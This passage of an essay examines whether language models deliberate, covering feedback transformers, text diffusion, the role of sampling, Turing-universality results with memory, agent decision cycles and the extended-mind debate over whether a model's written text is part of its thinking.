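Here h is the final hidden state at the previous position, x is the token sampled from it, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The multiplication is element by element, so the token acts as a filter on the hidden state. If the model writes "Rome", the bottom layer of the next pass can now receive information that "Italy" was almost as likely.

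Training is the difficult part. Each input now depends on the hidden state before it, which would force the network to process a training text one token at a time. Wang and colleagues avoid this by running the whole text through the network more than once:

1. The first pass is an ordinary one and computes a final hidden state at every position in parallel.
2. The second pass shifts these states one position to the right, combines them with the tokens, and again processes all positions in parallel.
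3. A third pass does the same with the states from the second.

With k passes, a hidden state can influence inputs up to k − 1 tokens later. Most training used only the first pass. In one run, 75% of batches used one pass and 25% used two, and the model became unstable when the feedback continued for longer than in training. Switching 3% of all batches to three passes made it stable.

The models had a billion parameters. After training on 400 billion tokens and some instruction tuning, one model solved 68.1% of GSM8K problems with the feedback switched off and 70.7% with it on. When it also processed the prompt twice, it solved 73.1%. Standard models solved 68.4% after training on the same number of tokens and 70.1% after a trillion. Because of the extra passes, training the feedback model took about as much compute as training a standard model on 600 billion tokens, so the feedback gave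 a real but modest advantage.

Before instruction tuning, the feedback also often shortened the written reasoning, as one would expect if the hidden state carried some of the intermediate results. The effect was weaker after tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect that the worked examples in the tuning data, which came from ordinary written reasoning, taught the model to write everything out again.

In another experiment, they tried to rebuild the model's key-value cache from its finished text, using a few parallel passes instead of repeating every step in order. Three passes were enough to predict the same next token at 99.88% of positions. They could not have reproduced a long unwritten calculation carried from token to token, with each step depending on the last. The test covered only four solutions, averaging 420 tokens, but in those the feedback seems to have done more to add richer information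 about recent tokens than to carry a long hidden chain of reasoning. None of the experiments tested whether the hidden state preserved rejected options.

### Text diffusion

Text diffusion models start with a passage of random tokens, called a canvas, and repeatedly revise all of it, rather than writing from left to right. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied one such model, from Google DeepMind, in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*

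At each step, every position on the canvas can attend to every other one, and the network predicts a token for each. A sampling procedure keeps the tokens the model is confident about and replaces the others with random ones. The next step also receives a probability-weighted mix of token vectors for each position, much as in soft thinking. The process stops when the predictions are confident and no longer change, usually after 12 to 16 steps. DiffusionGemma can therefore take more steps on some passages than on others, up to a limit of 48.

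DiffusionGemma can also change an answer after working out the reasoning. Asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told to give the answer before the reasoning, it initially favoured 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning further along the canvas, then changed the answer to 8, which is correct if 400 itself isn't counted. An ordinary model can write a correction later but can't change a token it has already written. DiffusionGemma still sometimes locks in a wrong answer, despite its ability to revise.

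Before settling on 9, the model gave roughly equal weight to two versions of the passage, one with a single-digit answer and one with a double-digit answer, most likely 12. The versions were whole sequences of words, with every word after the answer shifted by one place between them. But Engels and colleagues found this overlap only where the model was unsure about spacing, not between different ideas or plans.

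The model's opaque serial depth is at most 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if these drafts are unreadable and 1.1 times if they are readable. Engels and colleagues therefore restricted each position's mix to tokens with a probability above 3%. Performance didn't fall, and most of these tokens were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one. Programs that monitored the model's written output did about as well as with the ordinary model, perhaps partly because the model splits a long answer across many canvases and completes them in order.

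The finished text can still omit a necessary step. Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs it wrote the 3, used it to compute later terms, and only then replaced it. A reader can see this only if the drafts were saved.

### What sampling discards

| Design | What each step passes on | When it commits to a word | What people can read |
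|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | One token, about 17 bits | At every step | All the text |
| Coconut | One hidden state | When it returns to text | Some intermediate results, with a lens |
| Soft thinking | A mix of tokens | In practice, almost at once | The leading token, which mostly determines the next step |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | One token and one hidden state | At every step | The text but not the hidden state |
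| Text diffusion | A token and a mix of tokens for every position | When the canvas settles | The final text, and drafts if someone saves them |

These designs are meant to keep information that sampling discards, and that information would sometimes have helped. In one ProsQA example, the model trained on written steps followed a chain to a dead end and then invented a rule, "every yumpus is a rempus", to get out of it. Hao and colleagues found that Coconut's probabilities separated right from wrong categories better near the end of a chain than near the beginning, so a model that has to choose early does so when its probabilities are less reliable.

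But discarding a token doesn't necessarily discard an option. Suppose a model gives 60% to "tram" and 40% to "bus". If the word completes the sentence "You should take the", sampling picks an option before the model has compared them. If the word completes "First consider the", the model can write about the tram and then the bus. A model can even keep the alternatives separate throughout its text. *Parallel-R1* (2025) describes a model that stops at an uncertain point, writes out several independent lines of reasoning, and summarises them before continuing. Each line commits to a word at every step, but the summary can compare options developed over many steps. That is closer to Sloman's full deliberation than an equal mix of Burton and Corby is.

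Randomness can also be useful. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) finds that random sampling lets written reasoning do approximate counting. For example, a model could write out many random journeys from Ashby and estimate how often they reach Hale, which would be about a quarter of the time. Wu and colleagues improved soft thinking by adding random noise to the weights, so that the leading token didn't always dominate. With suitable noise, soft thinking did better than ordinary written reasoning.

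Sampling can be part of deliberation even though it doesn't compare options, because working out where an option leads usually means following it for several steps as if the model had chosen it. Sampling does the most harm when a single draw decides between options the model hasn't examined and the model never returns to the one it dropped.

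## Whether the deliberator is the network or the network with its text

Sampling happens outside the network, and the text it produces is also stored there. So if a model deliberates by writing, its deliberation depends partly on things outside the network. The text might be part of the system that deliberates, or only a tool the network uses. To decide between these views, we need to know which part of the system does which job.

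### What carries over from one token to the next

For an ordinary transformer, the argument for counting the text has four steps:

1. After training, the network's weights (its learned parameters) stay the same. They turn a text into probabilities for the next token, and this doesn't change them.
2. The sampling step picks a token, and the software adds it to the text.
3. The next pass needs only the weights and the longer text. The key-value cache saves time, but the network can rebuild it from the text.
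4. The text is therefore all that the system has to carry from one token to the next.

The third step is the least obvious. Suppose a server deletes the cache halfway through a long answer. It can run the text written so far through the network in one parallel pass, get back the same keys and values apart from small rounding differences, and continue. This works because later tokens can't affect earlier positions. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, calls this property substring invariance and writes it as:

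R(X[n]) ≈ R(X)[n]

When a language model processes only the first n tokens of a text, its hidden states at any layer are nearly the same as the ones it computes at those positions when it processes the whole text.

The text can be enough for the network to continue its reasoning without showing a reader everything the network has computed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its couplet about the carrot, its hidden states represented "rabbit" at the line break, before the word appeared in the text. The same weights would compute "rabbit" again from the same text, but another network might not, so the text is a complete state only for the network that wrote it.

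The argument is weaker for designs such as Coconut, which pass hidden states forward. The network can rebuild a series of continuous thoughts only by recomputing them one after another. An ordinary transformer can rebuild its cache in a single pass, so the cache can't contain the result of any unwritten chain of steps longer than one pass allows.

Without its text, the network has only a temporary store within each pass. A result that took several passes to work out survives only through what the model wrote. Longer-lasting storage (criterion 4) therefore belongs to the network with its text, and so do variable effort and backtracking (criteria 5 and 6), which a single pass can't provide.

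### A number puzzle

The Game of 24 shows how the parts work together. The player has to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives the example 4, 9, 10 and 13, with the solution (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24. A model's reasoning might go like this:

| Written line | What the network computes | What the text provides |
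|---|---|---|
| Try 9 + 13 = 22. That leaves 4, 10 and 22. | A first step to try, and its result | The four numbers |
| 22 + 10 − 4 = 28, and 22 + 4 − 10 = 16. Neither works. | Two totals, and a comparison of each with 24 | The three remaining numbers and the target |
| This looks like a dead end. Go back to 4, 9, 10 and 13. | A prediction that this start will fail | The failed attempts and the original numbers |
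| Try 13 − 9 = 4 instead. That leaves 4, 4 and 10. | A different first step, and its result | A record of the step to avoid |
| 10 − 4 = 6, and 6 × 4 = 24. | The last two calculations, and a decision to stop | The three remaining numbers |

Sampling also affects the search. Before the first line, the network might have given similar probabilities to starting with 9 + 13 and with 13 − 9, and the random draw settled which one the model explored first. Because the model later returned to the original numbers, an unlucky draw only delayed the answer.

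Each line takes many forward passes, and no single pass has to contain the whole search. The passes that write "13 − 9" don't need to work out again that 9 + 13 leads nowhere, because that result is already in the text. If someone deleted the second and third lines, the network might well generate 9 + 13 again. A strong model might still solve this puzzle in one pass and write the same lines without needing them.

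### A fixed network with a memory can run any program

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed how much a network can gain from a store outside it. A deterministic language model that reads a limited number of tokens is equivalent to a finite automaton, so there are many calculations it can't do for inputs of every length. Schuurmans connected such a model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to a memory of named values. The model acted as the processor of a simple computer, which repeated this cycle:

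1. Fetch the current instruction, which is a prompt, from the memory, and insert any stored values it refers to.
2. Run the model on the prompt.
3. Find the assignments in the model's output, such as "increase i by 1", and update the memory.
4. Stop if the next instruction is "halt".

Schuurmans programmed this computer to imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape. The machine has only 15 states and two symbols. For example, if it is in state A and reads a 0, it leaves the 0 unchanged, moves one place to the right and enters state B. There are 29 such cases, and Schuurmans checked that the model handled every one correctly. The code connecting the model to the memory did little more than match simple patterns, so the computing power didn't come from that code alone.

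Schuurmans could not get the model to process "if, then, else" instructions reliably and had to use simpler ones. Some other language models failed altogether.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed the separate memory and used only a string of symbols. Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 received a fixed prompt listing the rules, followed by two neighbouring symbols from the string. Its output was added to the end of the string, and the two-symbol window moved along one place. They checked all 2,027 rules needed to imitate the same universal machine. Both results use existing models with their weights unchanged, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's proof shows only that suitable weights exist.

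The 2024 result depends on several idealisations:

- The string can grow without limit.
- The model always outputs its most probable token, with no randomness.
- New symbols go onto the end of the whole string, even when the model has just read two symbols far from the end.
- For 16 of the rules, the model writes two symbols instead of one. With one symbol per step the string could never get longer, and the system could imitate only machines whose memory is no larger than their input.

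The method is also impractically slow. Simulating one move to the right on a tape represented by n symbols usually takes n(n − 1)² + 3n calls to the model, which is almost a billion for 1,000 symbols.

Computational universality isn't evidence that the network itself deliberates. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a 4-gram model, which predicts the next token from the previous three, would also be enough for universality. Such a model can be implemented as a lookup table of three-token combinations.

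But the result shows that a system can deliberate even if its processor only looks up rules. Unlike the lookup table of chess moves, a table of 2,027 rules that reads and extends a long enough string could run the tree-search chess program, although extremely slowly. The options and their scores would be in the string, and the table would be the same whether the string contained a chess program or a payroll program. It would therefore make little sense to attribute the deliberation to the table alone.

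### Models inside a decision cycle

Language agents use a language model to reason, plan and act, for example by controlling a robot or browsing the web. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares the language model in such an agent to a set of production rules, like the if-then rules in Soar. A prompt X can become X followed by any of several continuations, and the model assigns each a probability. Neither the rules nor the model determines the course of a whole task, so an agent also needs a memory and a procedure for using it.

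Sumers and colleagues describe language models as "stateless" because they keep no information between calls, but the agent's working memory persists. For each call, the software builds a prompt from part of this memory, then converts the model's output back into stored values. The working memory can therefore contain goals or observations that aren't in the model's current prompt.

The agent chooses actions in a repeated decision cycle. It proposes one or more actions, gives each a value, and selects one. If none is good enough, it can reject them all and propose others. Once it has selected an action, it carries it out, observes the result and starts again. The language model may propose actions, evaluate them or do both.

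Agents differ in how much of this cycle they use. Sumers and colleagues classify SayCan, a robot system, as only evaluating, because it scores every action in a short list. ReAct only proposes, since it reasons about the situation and then produces a single action. Tree of Thoughts proposes, evaluates and selects.

*Tree of Thoughts* (2023) came before today's reasoning models and used an ordinary program to control the search. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, the model suggests several next steps and estimates how promising each is. The program then searches the resulting tree either breadth-first or depth-first, which means following one line until it fails and then going back. The method did much better than a single chain of thought on the Game of 24, creative writing and small crosswords, but it used a lot of computation.

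In this design, the network provides essential suggestions and estimates, but the search program keeps the tree and decides when to backtrack. So neither the network nor the network with its text is a complete deliberator. A reasoning model that writes "go back to 4, 9, 10 and 13" controls the search itself, though the record of the search is still outside the network.

### Is the text only a notepad?

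The main objection to counting the text is that the network does all the thinking. Every proposal, total and decision to give up in the number puzzle came from a forward pass. The text only stored symbols for the network to read. Similarly, when an accountant adds up figures on paper, we say that the accountant did the sum.

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that objects outside the head can be part of a person's thinking. One of their examples is Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the imagination takes about a second, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. Players press the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers say that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also count when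 it happens outside.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while his counterpart Inga remembers it. They argue that Otto already believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she consulted her memory. This example is more controversial than the Tetris one because it is about beliefs. We need only their claim about processes to count the text as part of a model's deliberation.

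The same reasoning applies to the number puzzle. If the network stored "9 + 13 fails" in a hidden state and used it to choose a different first step, we would count the state as part of the deliberation. It seems arbitrary to exclude the same information just because it is in the text. Clark and Chalmers also require the outside resource to be reliably available, and a model's recent text is available at every step. Otto would still have some memory if he lost his notebook, but without the text the network couldn't even rebuild its cache.

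Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reply with a joke in which someone asks why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and is told that it was coupled to a mathematician. They complain that the extended-mind view ignores what happens inside the pencil. Critics of the extended mind call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. Aizawa (2012), in *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited*, describes it more generally as observing that something outside the head influences thinking and concluding that it is part of the thinking.

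Defenders such as Lassiter and Kagan (2013) argue that the charge fails. In *The coupling-constitution fallacy*, they describe the supposed mistake as moving from "x is coupled to y" to "x and y constitute z". According to Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, Adams and Aizawa accept that it is logically possible for thinking to extend beyond the head but deny that it actually does.

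Adams and Aizawa are right that a causal connection isn't enough. A data centre's cooling system affects a model's reasoning, since the computers would shut down without it, but it isn't part of the deliberation. The text has a more specific role because it stores the options and the results of testing them, and changing a result can change which option the model chooses. If someone changed the first line of the puzzle to say that 9 + 13 leaves 4, 10 and 24, a model that relied on the text would calculate different totals. A small change in the cooling water's temperature would not have this effect.

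The pencil joke also attributes the thinking to the wrong thing. On the view defended here, the whole system deliberates. The text is one part of that system and doesn't deliberate by itself, just as a chess program's memory chip doesn't. Adams and Aizawa could still object that playing the right role doesn't make a process cognitive. That objection may matter for whether a language model has a mind, but it matters less for deliberation, since Sloman's definitions are about what a mechanism does with its options.

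Applied consistently, the notepad objection would also exclude the hidden states from the deliberator. Inside a forward pass, attention and the MLPs do the computing, and the hidden states hold the results. Yet nobody calls a hidden state a mere notepad when it stores a candidate chess move. Excluding the temporary store would also remove the part that Sloman considered central to deliberation.

The objection is still right that most of the skill is in the network. A bad network given the same text would produce useless steps and fail to detect dead ends. And if a network can compare a few options within one pass, it can deliberate about them without writing anything.

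### Klein on the format of thought

Klein instead questions whether a transformer can represent complex structures the way people do. He distinguishes three families of formats for information. In a sublinear format, the items have no order, like Scrabble tiles in a bag. In a linear format, they are in a row, like a list. A supralinear format has more structure, like a family tree. Klein thinks cognitive science has shown that people need supralinear formats to process language.

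His argument starts with a transformer in which every position can attend to every other. If T is the transformer, X the input and P a rearrangement of the positions, then:

T(PX) = P T(X)

Rearranging the input only rearranges the output in the same way. The network can distinguish "cats eat fish" from "fish eat cats" only because each input vector also encodes its word's position. The network's basic format is therefore like the bag of tiles.

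Standard language models also prevent each position from attending to later ones. This gives the positions an order, but it also keeps later words from changing how the network represents earlier ones. Klein compares "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, but the network computes the same hidden state for it in both. He concludes that transformers have at most a linear format and don't process language as people do.

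He suggests that they instead learn to predict the states of an automaton that could have produced their training text. A network can often calculate these states in parallel, as in the shell game. Klein also describes language as a "discourse machine", a human invention whose conventions help people and models continue a text. He quotes the writer Heinrich von Kleist, who found that he could solve a problem by starting to explain it to his sister, because his ideas became clear as he spoke. Similarly, the words "that leaves" in the number puzzle prompt a list of the remaining numbers, which is needed for the next step.

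Klein's argument bears on criterion 3, because a plan with parts and sub-parts seems to need more structure than a list. But he accepts that the argument isn't decisive, because a later position could store information about the structure of the whole text so far. At "rod", for example, the network could represent that "fish" was a verb without changing the earlier hidden state. Klein sees no obvious way for transformers to do this in general. He also focuses on simple early models and says little about what happens when a model repeatedly reads its own output. He archived the paper as a draft he wasn't entirely happy with, although he stands by the general argument.

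The limit matters less if we count the text as part of the deliberator. The expression (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) is a string of symbols, but its brackets describe a tree in which two subtractions feed into one multiplication. Schuurmans and colleagues showed that simple operations on a string can imitate any computer, including one that works with trees and graphs. Even if Klein is right about a single pass, a network could use its text to build and compare structured plans. His argument would then be another reason to look for deliberation in the network and text together.

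### Tools, memory files and other agents

Once the text counts as part of the deliberator, it is harder to say where the deliberator ends. Sumers and colleagues count the agent's memories as internal, and tools, websites, people and other agents as external. This division works well for designing software, but where it falls depends partly on how someone built the agent. The same list of train times would be internal if the agent stored it in memory, but external if the agent checked it on a website every morning.

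*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls memory an "active participant" in an agent's thinking. A file does nothing by itself, but its contents can carry a decision from one session to another. Sumers and colleagues describe Reflexion, an agent that writes notes about its failures, for example that the kitchen has no dishwasher, and receives them in its prompt on later attempts. Suppose an agent rejects a route on Monday, saves the reason, and chooses another on Tuesday in a new conversation. The file is part of the deliberation because it holds the result of Monday's comparison, even though Monday's conversation is gone.

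The best way to draw the boundary is to ask what each part contributed to a particular choice. A part belongs to the deliberation if it stored the options, produced or evaluated them, or controlled the search. A calculator that works out 13 − 9 contributes a result but doesn't compare any options. A chess engine does compare moves, so if an agent asks it for a move and plays it, the engine deliberated about the move and the agent deliberated at most about whether to ask.

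Two agents can also deliberate together. One might suggest routes while the other looks for problems, and each might see only the other's messages. Neither agent's text has to contain the whole comparison of routes, so the pair is a better candidate for the deliberator than either agent alone. Clark and Chalmers give the similar example of people brainstorming around a table.

These cases make it misleading to call a set of weights the deliberator. A company can use the same weights in thousands of conversations at once, and the model may choose the tram in one and the bus in another. A single deliberation can also pass from one network to another. In the experiments by von Recum and colleagues, QwQ-32B continued reasoning that a weaker model had begun. The options already written stayed the same, but a different network evaluated them from then on.

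It is more accurate to say that a run of the system deliberates, meaning a series of forward passes together with the text and any other parts that helped make the choice. "Claude compared the two routes" is shorthand for such a run. We can usually credit a person who works on paper without mentioning the paper, partly because the person remembers the decision afterwards. But a network's weights don't change during a conversation, so if a user asks in a new conversation why the model chose the tram, and nobody has saved the earlier text, the model can only suggest a plausible reason.
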